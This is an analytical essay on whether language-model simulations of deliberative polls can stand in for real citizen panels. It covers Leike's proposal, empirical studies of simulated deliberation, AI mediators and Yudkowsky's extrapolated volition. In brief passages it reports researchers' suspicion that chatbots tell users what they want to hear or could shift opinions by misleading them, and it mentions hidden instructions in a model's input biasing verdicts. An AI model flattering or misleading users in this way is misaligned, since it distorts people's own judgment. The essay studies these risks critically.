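Forums like Meta's can consider a few dozen questions at a time, but chatbot developers have to settle far more. In March 2023 Jan Leike, who then helped lead OpenAI's research on making AI systems act as people intend, suggested that language models could answer the rest by imitating a mini-public. He published *A proposal for importing society's values* on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The post's subtitle describes the proposal as a way of building towards extrapolated volition.

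### Leike's proposal

Leike estimates that a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. One panel could write a constitution for a chatbot, but no panel could judge every example that goes into training it. Companies therefore decide most questions of value by themselves, and Leike fears that the most profitable answers will win. He proposes a cheaper approximation in four steps:

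1. Collect questions of value, for example by paying people to flag chatbot conversations that are controversial or fall into a grey area of the company's rules.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions with help from an AI assistant, and record their discussions and decisions. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views.
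3. Train a language model on the recordings, so that it continues a discussion as a person with a given background would.
4. On a new question, let several copies of the model deliberate, each with a different background, and combine their conclusions, for instance by voting.

At 2023 prices, a dollar would have bought dozens of hours of simulated discussion. Leike imagines a button beside each ChatGPT answer that users could press to contest it. This would start a simulated mini-public, whose discussion the user could read or join. If the simulated panel disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers. He does not want simulations to replace real panels or other democratic institutions, and he says important decisions should always involve people.

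Leike's proposal idealizes people much less than Yudkowsky's, because its simulated citizens are supposed to have the values of people alive today. When those values change, developers would have to record new deliberations and retrain the model, so simulated moral progress could never get ahead of real moral progress. In the longer term, Leike would like the simulated citizens to be smarter than the people they imitate, but he points out that people who learn more and think more critically often change their values too. A developer would have to decide which of those changes to allow, much as Ahlstrom-Vij had to decide whether a better informed voter should keep her party affiliation.

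Leike also warns that language models pick up stereotypes from their training text, and that it is technically difficult to make a simulated person learn about a subject and change her mind as a real one would. Two studies from September 2026 suggest that both problems are serious.

### Six models and the Shin-Kori reactors

Jang and colleagues compared simulated deliberation with South Korea's 2017 poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. They had no individual records for the panel, so they drew 498 respondents from the first telephone survey to match the 471 panel members in initial opinion, sex and age. They gave a language model each respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, and asked it to answer as that person.

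These simulated citizens answered once before receiving any information and again after reading short summaries of both sides' arguments. They then discussed the issue in groups of six for three rounds and answered a final time. The table shows what percentage of those who chose a side wanted to resume construction.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
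| **Real panel** | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

Initial support among the same respondents ranged from 29 to 89 percent, depending on which model simulated them. Reading the summaries lowered support in five of the six models, by as much as 28 points, whereas information had slightly raised it in the real panel. All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, although GPT-4.1-mini's majority was too small to distinguish from an even split.

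Every model put the simulated groups in the right order in at least 17 of the 21 comparisons where the real groups differed by more than five points. But the simulated groups' support was still 10 to 32 points away from the real groups' on average, so a model could correctly show that one party's voters favored nuclear power more than another's while misjudging the level of support in both groups.

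The poll is famous enough that all six models could state its outcome when asked directly. To check whether this had affected the results, the researchers gave the plant an invented name. No model's results came more than two points closer to the real panel's, and three models' results moved further away. The new name also lowered initial support among GPT-6-luna's simulated respondents from 70 to 43 percent, although their profiles had not changed.

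The simulation was much simpler than the real event, with no expert sessions or moderators. Several of the models were small and cheap, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might do better. But the lack of experts cannot explain the errors in the first column, because the real respondents had not heard from any experts at that stage either.

### Movement without discussion

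To test whether the simulated citizens were responding to one another, Jang and colleagues also reran the groups as "sealed monologues", in which each citizen spoke as often as before but saw only its own earlier speeches. On the reactors, this changed the final result by less than three points in four models, and by six and nine points in the other two.

Researchers can attribute a change of opinion to a discussion only if people who missed it changed their opinions less, as happened on tax sharing in New Haven. In the simulation, the citizens who heard nobody else changed their opinions about as much as those who did, so most of the change cannot be an effect of the discussion.

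Real people can also change their minds by thinking alone, so movement in a monologue is not in itself a failure. But the simulated movement had a different source, the model's default leanings. In a separate experiment, the researchers took 640 fictional Koreans from an existing collection of profiles and had them discuss policies on the environment and the low birth rate. On six of seven questions, groups playing these characters ended in about the same place whether they had all started in favour of an option, all started against it or started evenly split. They mostly ended on the side that the model had initially given most of the 640 characters. The discussion had a small additional effect, mainly on the one question where the characters' first answers were fairly evenly divided.

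The number of simulated citizens who switched sides also depended heavily on the prompt. About half switched when the prompt did not mention their initial position. When one added line stated it, almost none switched with GPT-6-sol, and at most 27 percent did with any model. A researcher can therefore change how often simulated citizens switch sides without changing the arguments.

Telling the simulated citizens how their real counterparts had first answered on the reactors gave five of the six models a majority for resuming construction. The apparent improvement came mostly from repeating those answers. When a simulated citizen's own opinion after reading the summaries conflicted with the real person's first answer, the simulated citizen ended up on the real person's side at least 88 percent of the time. Repeating the first answers works well for this poll because the balance of opinion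 in the real panel hardly changed.

Another test held the argument constant and varied its supposed source. With GPT-6-sol, 93 percent of simulated citizens switched sides when the prompt presented an opposing argument as their own last statement, 75 percent when it gave no source, and 18 percent when it attributed the argument to another participant. Whatever the right amount of influence is, simulated citizens who mostly ignore other participants are a poor model of a mini-public.

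Readers can't see any of this in a transcript. Other language models rated how well speakers justified their views, respected others and responded to them. Groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well as groups in which about half did. A civil, well-argued simulated debate is therefore not evidence that anyone in it is deliberating.

The simulated Koreans were also too alike. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers on a question 4 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 46 or 47 percent for two simulated people. Adding a written life story to the demographic facts did not bring the average answers closer to those of the population. This is discouraging for Leike's idea of giving the model a page or two about each person, though his participants would write their own pages.

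### Hostility between simulated partisans

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used data from America in One Room to study how partisans see each other. The researchers gave each model 13 facts about a participant, such as party, age, race and income. The model answered questions as that person before and after reading a balanced briefing. Five questions were about the other side, such as whether "those people" don't know enough or aren't thinking clearly. The table shows the average change on a scale from 0 to 10, where positive numbers mean more hostility.

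| | Simulated people | Change in hostility |
|---|---|---|
| **Real participants** | – | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 |

Hostility rose among the Democrats, Republicans and independents simulated by GPT-5.1, although it had fallen in all three groups of real participants. In three other models hostility fell, but by five to seven times too much, and in DeepSeek V3 it hardly changed. An official who relied on GPT-5.1 might conclude that deliberation makes people more hostile to each other, while one who relied on Gemini would greatly overestimate how much it reduces hostility. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, where its simulated opinions moved in the opposite direction from real participants' opinions on 12 of 47.

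Wali and Tayyab think the models reproduce a stereotype of how a partisan would respond instead of working out what the briefing would change, though they acknowledge that the answers alone cannot establish this. As a control, they replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times as far as it fell among real people after a long weekend of deliberation. Compared with these articles, the political briefing made GPT-5.1's partisans 1.25 points more hostile and Gemini's 0.61 points less hostile. Without the control, a researcher could easily mistake the effect of inserting any text for the effect of the information in the briefing.

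Some of the error may come from the wording, since the models may partly have been guessing whom "those people" referred to. When the researchers named the opposing party instead, GPT-5.1's rise shrank to 0.24 points and Gemini's fall shrank to 0.34, which is close to the human figure. They left independents out of this version, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

The comparison with people is also uneven because the models only read a briefing, whereas the Dallas participants also met members of the other party. Fishkin and his colleagues attribute much of the warming there to that contact. Nobody measured how the briefing alone affected the participants' hostility. It may have had little effect or even increased hostility, since the Danes who prepared at home for the euro poll learned mainly facts that suited their own side. Letting the simulated voters see one another's responses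 reduced GPT-5.1's rise to 0.17 but increased Gemini's fall to about 18 times the human figure. Newer versions of all five models were available by the time the study appeared, so its exact numbers are weak evidence about current models, but a study of any model needs an irrelevant-text control.

### What a successful simulation would have to show

Leike discusses three ways to check a simulation. Developers could measure how well the model predicts the words of the recorded discussions, but this would mostly reward it for copying people's phrasing. They could ask the people it imitates how well it represents them. Or they could compare its conclusions with those of a real mini-public on the same question, which he considers the most relevant test and the most expensive.

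For that comparison, a simulation need not match the panel exactly, because a second real panel wouldn't either. With two independent samples of 471 people and about 59 percent support, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.59 × 0.41/471), or 3.2 percentage points, so the two results would usually fall within about six points of each other. A simulation that reliably came that close would be roughly as informative as holding the poll again. The best of the six models missed the Shin-Kori result by ten points.

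A simulation should also beat simple forecasts. A forecast of no change from the first survey would have missed the final Shin-Kori figure by only two points. Regression estimates of informed opinion, which need only a good survey, are another baseline. The most useful tests are therefore questions on which deliberation changed opinion a lot, such as Mongolia's proposed second chamber.

Researchers could first test only whether a simulation correctly predicts the direction of opinion change. On 20 unrelated proposals, random guessing would get 15 or more right about 2 percent of the time, so a score of 15 would be decent evidence of skill. Proposals in the same poll are related because they share participants and a briefing booklet, so the test would need several polls. The researchers should also publish the predictions before each poll takes place, since a model's training data may include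 the results of past polls.

A simulation needs more than accurate averages, because the model may produce them in a way that will not work on the next question. Simulated opinions should respond to the arguments much as people's do, and hardly at all to irrelevant text, such as articles about pasta. They should vary as much as real opinions, and the simulated people who change their minds should roughly match the real people who do. Small changes in the prompt, or a switch to another good model, should not reverse the result. A simulation that passed these tests on energy might still fail on abortion or immigration, so developers would have to keep holding some real mini-publics as a check, as Leike recommends.

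No one has yet tested his full proposal in this way. Neither of the September studies trained a model on recorded deliberations; both asked existing models to play people described in short profiles. Results are more favourable when researchers collect more information from each person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Daniel Jarrett and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, came closer to Leike's third step. They trained models to stand in for individuals in a consensus-finding exercise and reported that this was feasible. But predicting a person's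 present opinions, or what she would say about a draft statement, is easier than predicting what she will think after a weekend of hearing both sides.

Even a simulation that matched the results of real deliberative weekends would support only a small part of the case for extrapolated volition. Researchers have no real result against which to check a simulation of what humanity would want if it had grown up further together. The further an extrapolation goes beyond anything people have actually done, the less those matches would count as evidence for it.

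### Informing real people

When a chatbot helps a real person think about an issue, she can report her own conclusion, so the chatbot does not have to predict it. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether such conversations affect opinion in the same way as deliberative polls. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of six chatbots and one of 12 topics. The topics covered 65 proposals from four earlier polls, including America in One Room and Meta's forum on chatbots. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the chatbot, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest discussed travel.

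Across the proposals, the average shifts after these conversations correlated positively with the shifts in the polls. The correlation was statistically significant for both the political proposals and those about chatbots, and it did not appear among the people who had talked about travel. The six chatbots had similar effects, although participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

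This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to inform people cheaply. It also bears on whether people need to talk to one another, which the New Haven experiment left open. If ten minutes alone with a chatbot moves average opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll, some of the poll's effect probably comes from information rather than from talking with other participants. The match might have been weaker on other subjects, though. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since 2019, and it was one of the issues on which the Dallas participants moved furthest.

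The conversations did not bring the parties closer. In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans on these proposals shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. After the chatbot conversations, it was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change. This result is compatible with the correlation in average shifts. Suppose Democrats start at 7 on a proposal and Republicans at 3. If a chatbot lowers both averages by half a point, overall opinion moves as it might in a deliberative poll, but the gap is still four points.

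Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots tell users what they want to hear more than a stranger from the other party would. Alternatively, meeting the stranger may itself narrow the gap between the parties. Their experiment could not separate these explanations, and they had not preregistered the comparison of party gaps.

They warn developers against training chatbots to reproduce the results of deliberative polls. A chatbot could shift people's opinions in the same direction as a poll did by misleading them. If a poll's briefing booklet was slanted, a chatbot that corrected the slant would score worse. Developers would do better to treat a large difference from the polls as a reason to read the conversations and find out why.

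Simulated discussions might also help inform people, even if they cannot predict what people would think. Jang and colleagues suggest using them to bring out arguments. In their debates, the average simulated citizen gave 2.3 distinct reasons in its first speech and 4.1 by the end, and about three-quarters gave reasons for both sides. They had no data on whether real people would raise the same arguments. But an advisory committee preparing a briefing booklet could check the simulated arguments for any it had overlooked. It could judge each argument on its merits, regardless of how many simulated citizens had agreed with it.

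### Mediating between people

A language model can also help a group of people find something they agree on. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a mediator for small groups in Britain. Each member wrote an opinion on a question. One model drafted several statements on the group's behalf, and another predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose one statement. The members criticized it, and the first model revised it.

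In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the resulting statements to those written by human mediators, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. Like Leike's proposal, the system relies on predictions, but it uses them only to choose a draft. Participants whose opinions it predicts wrongly can see the statement and object to it.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* considers whether AI mediators could ease Fishkin's trilemma by allowing many more people to deliberate on fair terms. Software mediation would be cheap, but like automated moderation, it could not ensure that a representative group takes part.

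Mediation also differs from a deliberative poll in that it seeks agreement among participants. A mediator that keeps offering a group new versions of a joint statement might persuade those who disagree or wear them down. To find out which happens, researchers could give some groups the same arguments without a joint statement, then ask everyone privately for their opinions some weeks later.

The mediator's developers also gain some influence, because a group may find several statements acceptable and the software selects which one its members see. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) recommends keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions and using them in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information and organize. A mediated statement fits that role if the group can reject it and outsiders can see the drafts that were not chosen.

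## Whether real deliberation has a legitimacy that calculation lacks

Suppose a government plans a deliberative poll of 500 people on raising the state pension age, and a company offers instead a cheap forecast of the result by the next day. The company published forecasts before forty earlier polls, and its errors had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. It now predicts that 58 percent of the panel would finish the weekend in favour. No existing system is nearly this accurate (the best simulation of the Shin-Kori panel missed by ten points), but better data and models might one day make such an offer possible.

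Anyone who regards a deliberative poll only as a way to measure opinion should accept the company's forecast in its place. A panel of 500 only estimates what the whole public would think after the same weekend. Its standard error is about 2.2 points, or 2.9 if members of the same small group influence one another slightly. Part of the company's typical 3.5-point error in predicting a panel's result is therefore sampling error in the panel. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the forecast's own error is √(3.5² − 2.9²), or about 2 points, which makes it a better guide than the panel to what the whole public would think. The forecast would inherit any bias in who attends such events and what organizers tell them, but the panel has those biases too, so any reason to prefer the panel must be something other than accuracy.

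### Grounds for preferring the panel

The most obvious difference is that real people made the panel's judgment. Fishkin (1992), in *The Quest for Justice*, writes that actual consent binds people as a promise does. A hypothetical promise does not bind anyone. A surgeon who is certain a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her. If she is unconscious, he may go by what she would have wanted, but only because he cannot ask. That exception might cover the thousands of small questions about chatbots that Jan Leike wanted simulated panels to answer, since no real panel could get through them, but it does not cover the pension age, because the government can ask people about that.

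Fishkin also objects to relying on hypothetical choices because theorists have proposed several, each with a claim to be impartial, and nobody has actually committed to any of them. Small changes in the assumptions can also reverse the result. Suppose people must choose, without knowing who they will be, between a society where half of them have 10 units of income and half have 40, and one where everyone has 20. If they assume an equal chance of being anyone, as the economist John Harsanyi proposed, the first looks better because its average income is 25. If they have no idea of the odds and guard against the worst case, as John Rawls proposed, the second looks better. Two companies that defined "what people would think" slightly differently could likewise disagree, even if both calculated correctly.

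Actual choices have their own defect, since people may make them after indoctrination or under pressure. Fishkin therefore treats actual choices as binding provided they can withstand the charge that they were made in this way. A deliberative poll is meant to meet this condition by having real people choose after hearing both sides.

A promise can create an obligation that a calculation cannot, but it binds only the person who makes it. Participants in a deliberative poll promise nothing. They fill in a questionnaire in private and often disagree. Even if all 500 participants had signed a contract to work until 70, nobody else would have to do the same.

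Another ground for legitimacy is that everyone had an equal chance of taking part. Fishkin and Luskin define political equality as equal voting power, meaning each person is equally likely to cast the deciding vote, and they point out that choosing the voters by lot preserves it. A calculation could apparently do better by including everybody. Yudkowsky's proposal includes all of humanity but does not count people equally. A strong, settled wish of 10 percent might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60 percent. A designer could instead count everyone equally.

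A lottery distributes a small amount of power fairly, which bears on normative legitimacy, while including everyone's data in a calculation makes the estimate more representative, which bears on reliability. A woman drawn by lot can use her place however she likes, including in ways that nobody would have guessed from her age, job and party. In a model, she would contribute only the data the company holds about her. If it holds only those three facts, the model will treat her the same as everyone else who shares them. Richer data would reduce her privacy but bring the model closer to her actual opinions, and even then she would have nothing to decide.

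Participants in a real panel can also reject the way organizers have framed the question. They can ask experts about an option the booklet leaves out or tell a journalist that the moderator was biased. An accurate simulation would produce the same objections, but the company would decide whether to publish them. It could instead change the prompt and rerun the simulation until nobody objected. Objections from real participants are harder to suppress, which makes organizers answerable to people they do not control.

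Deliberative polls provide this protection only weakly. Participants in Meta's chatbot forum could criticize the 36 proposals but could rate only those. Citizens' assemblies provide more protection, since their members often write their own recommendations. A calculation would have some of the same protection if an independent body received every simulated complaint and had to publish them all.

### Checking and contesting the result

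The organizers of a deliberative poll can publish the briefing booklet, the questionnaire and recordings of the discussions, and a company that simulates deliberation could likewise publish its code, its data and every simulated speech. A large part of the dispute over using language models in government is about whether that would be enough. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, a later version of *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, argue that it would not. A majority vote follows a rule that everyone can understand and check, but they argue that there is no explicit rule to inspect when a language model turns people's opinions into a verdict. The losing side then has little reason to accept the result, since a second run may give a different answer and nobody can guarantee that the model's biases or an instruction hidden in its input had no effect.

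Human minds are opaque too, since nobody can inspect why a participant changed her mind about pensions, and her own explanation may be mistaken. The panel's advantage is that organizers count answers participants can confirm they gave. A simulation could also end with a count, which would meet part of the objection, but simulated citizens cannot confirm their answers. Jang and colleagues also found that simulated transcripts can read well even when the speakers are not responding to each other.

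Openness mainly supports reliability, because it helps outsiders find mistakes. It also has some normative value, since people who have to live with a decision are entitled to see how the government reached it. Yudkowsky would not give his AI this openness, because he thinks that if it argued with people or displayed its reasoning, they would start asking it for answers instead of working out their own philosophies. This worry about human independence is reasonable, but without openness people would be living with the results of a calculation they could not examine.

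Critics can also contest a deliberative poll by holding another one with different materials. Calculations are much easier to repeat, and if the model were public, opponents could run it thousands of times with their own assumptions. However, all those runs would share the model's errors, which a second panel could avoid by bringing in new people. Critics who think the model is wrong about what people would conclude also need to compare its results with the conclusions of people who have actually deliberated, since those are the only direct evidence.

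The "known error rate" in the company's offer has the same source. It describes forty past polls, and it will go out of date as the public, the issues and the model change. The government could keep checking it by holding a real panel on one question in ten, chosen at random, or two panels a year if there are twenty questions. But if the forecast's own error doubled from 2 points to 4, its typical miss against a real panel would grow only from 3.5 points to about 4.9, because the panels' sampling error would hide part of the change. The government would need about 25 panels, held over more than twelve years, to have a good chance of noticing the doubling. Forecasts could therefore replace most panels, but the government would still have to hold more than a token number.

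### If the forecast were perfect

These problems would disappear if the forecast were never wrong. If it always gave the panel's exact result, along with a complete and accurate transcript of what the participants would have said, the government would learn nothing from holding the panel.

If the panel had the power to decide, even an accurate prediction of its decision still could not replace the decision itself. An exit poll that was never wrong would not elect anyone, because voters confer power on a government by voting. A country that installed the predicted winner without holding the election would take away voters' power to choose their government, even though the same person would be in office. Similarly, if a law required a panel of citizens to approve any rise in the pension age, a forecast of approval would not meet the requirement.

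But most deliberative polls have no such power. Fishkin answers Cristina Lafont's objection to blind deference by treating a panel's conclusions as advice, and a perfect forecast of the panel would contain the same advice and the same reasons. The more Fishkin's defenders stress that a panel only advises, the harder it is for them to say what the government would lose by using the forecast instead. If they claim more authority for the panel, they have to explain why 500 people have the right to decide for everyone else.

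They can reply, in part, that advice can matter because of who gives it and what happens while those people work it out. *The Dialogue of Justice* (Fishkin, 1992) proposes a "self-reflective society", whose citizens decide their own fate through unconstrained dialogue. It presents deliberative opinion polls, in which ordinary citizens explore issues directly with candidates before an election, as one practical step towards that society. On this view the event is part of a national conversation. Candidates have to answer questions they did not choose, viewers watch people like themselves change their minds, and participants go home and argue with their families. A forecast delivered to a minister would produce none of this. How much of it a deliberative poll produces depends on how many people notice the poll, and most of the polls in Texas or on Meta's products can hardly have affected wider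 public discussion.

Lazar and Manuali take a similar view of what a good prediction would leave out. They name six values that democratic institutions serve:

- **Equality:** everyone has an equal say in how the state uses its power.
- **Authorisation:** those who hold power have it from the people and answer to them.
- **Participation:** people exercise civic virtue by taking part in politics.
- **Conciliation:** opponents find compromises, and losers have reason to accept defeat.
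- **Transformation:** people change their views by engaging with one another.
- **Collective intelligence:** decisions draw on what many different people know.

They consider AI systems that would vote on behalf of individual citizens, and assume for the sake of argument that the systems work well. They grant that such proxies might represent people more faithfully than politicians do, and that the experiment is worth running. But they object that people don't develop civic virtue by handing politics over to a machine, and that proxies cannot give people the experience of seeing a question from an opponent's side. They also suspect that deliberation among proxies would bring out less information and fewer new ideas than real political conflict. This last objection would not apply to a perfect forecast, which by definition includes any idea the panel would have had, but the first two still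 would.

These are strong reasons not to let a calculation replace elections or public debate, but much weaker reasons to hold a particular deliberative poll, because hardly anyone gets to take part in it. Lazar and Manuali are also cautious about deliberative experiments. They suspect that almost any method of deciding would look attractive under the conditions of the AI projects they reviewed, where participants sat in a privileged, jury-like position and discussed problems that mostly did not concern them directly.

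### The view from outside the panel

A 63-year-old builder whom the government did not invite may see little difference between a real deliberation and a predicted one. In one case, 500 strangers have concluded that he should work longer, and in the other, a computer has predicted that they would. He did not agree to or take part in either procedure. Both rely on an inference about what people like him would think, either from a sample to the public or from earlier panels to this one. Organizers or programmers chose the conditions in both. A weekend with different experts might have ended with 48 percent in favor, and a forecast of the planned weekend would reproduce the effect of the organizers' choice of experts.

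A parliament could also authorize either method. Mongolia's wrote deliberative polls into law, and another could do the same for calculated forecasts after a public debate, while giving citizens the right to demand a real panel. The forecasts would then have a democratic origin that many past deliberative polls lacked. Lafont would presumably object to both methods, because in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy* she values deliberation for letting citizens take part in governing themselves.

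A real panel still offers the builder something that a perfect forecast would not. He can find out who took part, hear a roofer from another town explain why she changed her mind, and judge whether her reasons apply to him. A forecast could give him the same words, but he could not ask her about anything the transcript leaves out. Unlike the predicted members of a panel that never met, she might also become his ally and protest if the government misrepresents the result, as members of the French climate assembly did when their government disappointed them.

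Real deliberation therefore has some legitimacy that calculation lacks, but less than its advocates tend to claim. This legitimacy comes from the participants' freedom to surprise, question and embarrass the people who convened them, and it is greatest when the panel has real power or the public is paying attention. The final percentage does not confer it, so someone who learns only that 58 percent were in favour has no more reason to obey than if the number had come from a good forecast.

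The stakes also matter. Lazar and Manuali say that equality and authorisation should concern people far more when the state uses force than when a company sets a chatbot's manners. Calculation might be good enough to decide how cheerful a chatbot should be by default, although even a small default can affect many users.

### Depth of idealization and recognition

The forecast in the example extends only to a weekend of discussion. Yudkowsky wants to go much further to allow for moral progress. People in the past regarded slavery as normal and harmless, and he thinks some common practice today probably deserves the same horror we now feel at slavery. A weekend with a balanced booklet is unlikely to reveal which one. Shallow idealization corrects mistakes that some people make, but it can miss those that nearly everyone shares. For example, a deliberative poll of voters in the slave-owning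 American South would have had slave owners on its advisory committee, and "balance" would have meant giving their arguments equal space.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) distinguishes three distances between a person and her extrapolated wishes. At a short distance, she would readily agree with them once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before they became obvious. At a long distance, she would find them "blankly incomprehensible". Extrapolating further might remove more errors, but fewer people can tell whether it has removed an error or added one.

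| What the method changes | Example | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| One false belief | Learning how small the foreign-aid budget is | The person herself, at once |
| A weekend of information and discussion | A deliberative poll | The participants, and anyone who questions them |
| The same, by calculation | A forecast of the poll | Nobody directly, though a real panel can test it |
| Years of learning and moral growth | A medium-distance extrapolation | The person herself, but only after a long education |
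| Intelligence and character, beyond present understanding | A long-distance extrapolation | Nobody now alive |

Yudkowsky argues that, in dealings between human beings, nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering in others' lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He applies the same rule to politicians who claim to know what someone really wants while that person protests. By this standard, neither a forecast nor a panel would justify a government in telling the builder that he would support a higher pension age if he thought about it properly.

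Yudkowsky relaxes the limit for a superintelligent AI because he thinks it would extrapolate far more reliably and without the human urge to meddle. He also doubts that people's reactions are a fair test of a deep extrapolation. An American of 1800 who saw the country in 2000 would find much of it appalling, including many things that Americans now consider progress. A good future would also shock people today in some ways, so if they could veto whatever shocked them, they might veto their own moral growth. But a future that had gone wrong would shock them too, and they and the programmers might be unable to tell the difference.

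He compromises by letting someone stop the process but not steer it. The programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts irrevocably and answers only yes or no. Programmers who disliked the outcome could switch the AI off and try another method of extrapolation. He suggests a limit of about three attempts, because choosing among many outcomes would amount to choosing the future themselves. Three options give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence. He admits that a Last Judge would be difficult to set up safely, and that the theory of safe AI might make one unnecessary.

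This is very little checking for a decision about everyone's future. A deliberative poll has hundreds of participants, any of whom can say what was wrong with the process. Yudkowsky does not claim that his AI's conclusions would have moral authority, and he says he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match them. He defends the proposal as the fairest thing that programmers in an absurd position could do, and as emergency help until people are wise enough to vote on such matters directly. He thinks it would work out better for people than the alternatives. That is a claim about reliability rather than legitimacy, and it is the hardest one in the table to test.

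Extrapolating people's wishes further may also leave less agreement to act on. Yudkowsky's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, limits the AI to what most extrapolated people would predictably want. A commenter in *CEV*, a forum discussion of the idea, argues that more extrapolation makes such agreement harder, and would look for humanity's shared wishes first and extrapolate afterwards. But more knowledge could also bring people together by settling factual disputes. Deliberative polls have sometimes narrowed disagreement and sometimes widened it.

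The government with the pension forecast would benefit from Yudkowsky's rule that extrapolated wishes should block action more easily than they prompt it. If people's far wiser future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody now understands, that is a good reason not to destroy all the cheesecakes, but a poor reason to make everyone eat more of them. Later in the same essay, he doubted whether such rules belonged in the AI's starting design, since they might make the design too hard to improve. Likewise, if the government forecasts that considered opinion would turn against a popular policy, it has good reason to pause and convene a panel, but not to impose an unpopular policy.

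The size of the predicted change matters as well. If 57 percent of the public already supports a higher pension age and the forecast is 58 percent, the government can reasonably save the money a real deliberation would cost, because people can recognize the result as what they already think. If only 35 percent supports it and the forecast is still 58, the government would be overruling what most people say because a company predicts they would say something else after deliberating. It then needs real participants who changed their minds while deliberating and can explain why to everyone else.

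Showing people the result is a partial substitute. In one project that Lazar and Manuali describe, a language model wrote statements representing participants' views on abortion policy, and 84 percent of participants said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali suspect that people would be harder to please if more depended on the answer. People also recognize an opinion as their own most easily when the calculation hasn't changed it. A person will accept a better-written version of her present opinion, but this is no evidence about whether she would accept an opinion she does not yet hold.

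### What people think of AI in deliberation

The closest evidence on whether people would accept the forecast as legitimate concerns a smaller role for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) ran a preregistered survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany. They randomly assigned respondents to read about a deliberation in which either AI or humans carried out the supporting tasks. People who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected the deliberation to be of lower quality. This "AI penalty", as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call it, was smaller among people who saw benefits for society in AI or tended to think of it as humanlike, and larger among those who saw risks.

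They warn of a new divide in participation, based on attitudes to AI instead of education or other demographics. This could distort an otherwise well-drawn sample. Suppose half the public distrusts AI, and 30 percent of the distrustful accept an invitation to a forum with an automated moderator, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. The distrustful would make up 43 percent of participants instead of 50. This might not matter much in a forum on pensions, but it could change the result of one on regulating AI. The participants in Stanford's online forums who rated the automated moderator highly had already agreed to attend, so we can't tell from their ratings how many people it put off.

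People may also dislike something when they read a description of it but accept it after using it. The German respondents were judging AI that assists human deliberation. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) recommend this role for AI in *Position*. They want it to summarize, translate and moderate while citizens reach their own conclusions, partly because they think people must deliberate themselves to gain benefits such as greater empathy. If many people are wary even of AI that assists them, they would probably be warier of a system that reached the conclusion without them.

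In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) report a similar result from an experiment in which 572 people judged EU decisions made by politicians, by an AI system, or by the two together. Respondents tended to regard an AI system deciding alone as illegitimate. They rated politicians who worked with AI about as highly as politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results, but not on how much say citizens had.

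In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, however, 51 percent of European respondents said they would replace some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Some were probably expressing a low opinion of politicians, and few can have thought about how the algorithm would work. Their answers were raw opinion on a subject new to most people, the kind of opinion that changed most in the Texas and New Haven deliberations.

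None of these studies offered people the choice in the pension example. A suitable experiment would describe the same decision to everyone and vary only whether it came from a real panel, a forecast with a published error rate, or a forecast that a real panel had confirmed. It should include some people who dislike the outcome, because they are the ones whose acceptance matters. A government could also hold a deliberative poll on which decisions, if any, it may base on forecasts. The company could predict the result of that poll too, but people who doubt that a prediction can represent their views would have no reason to accept the predicted result.
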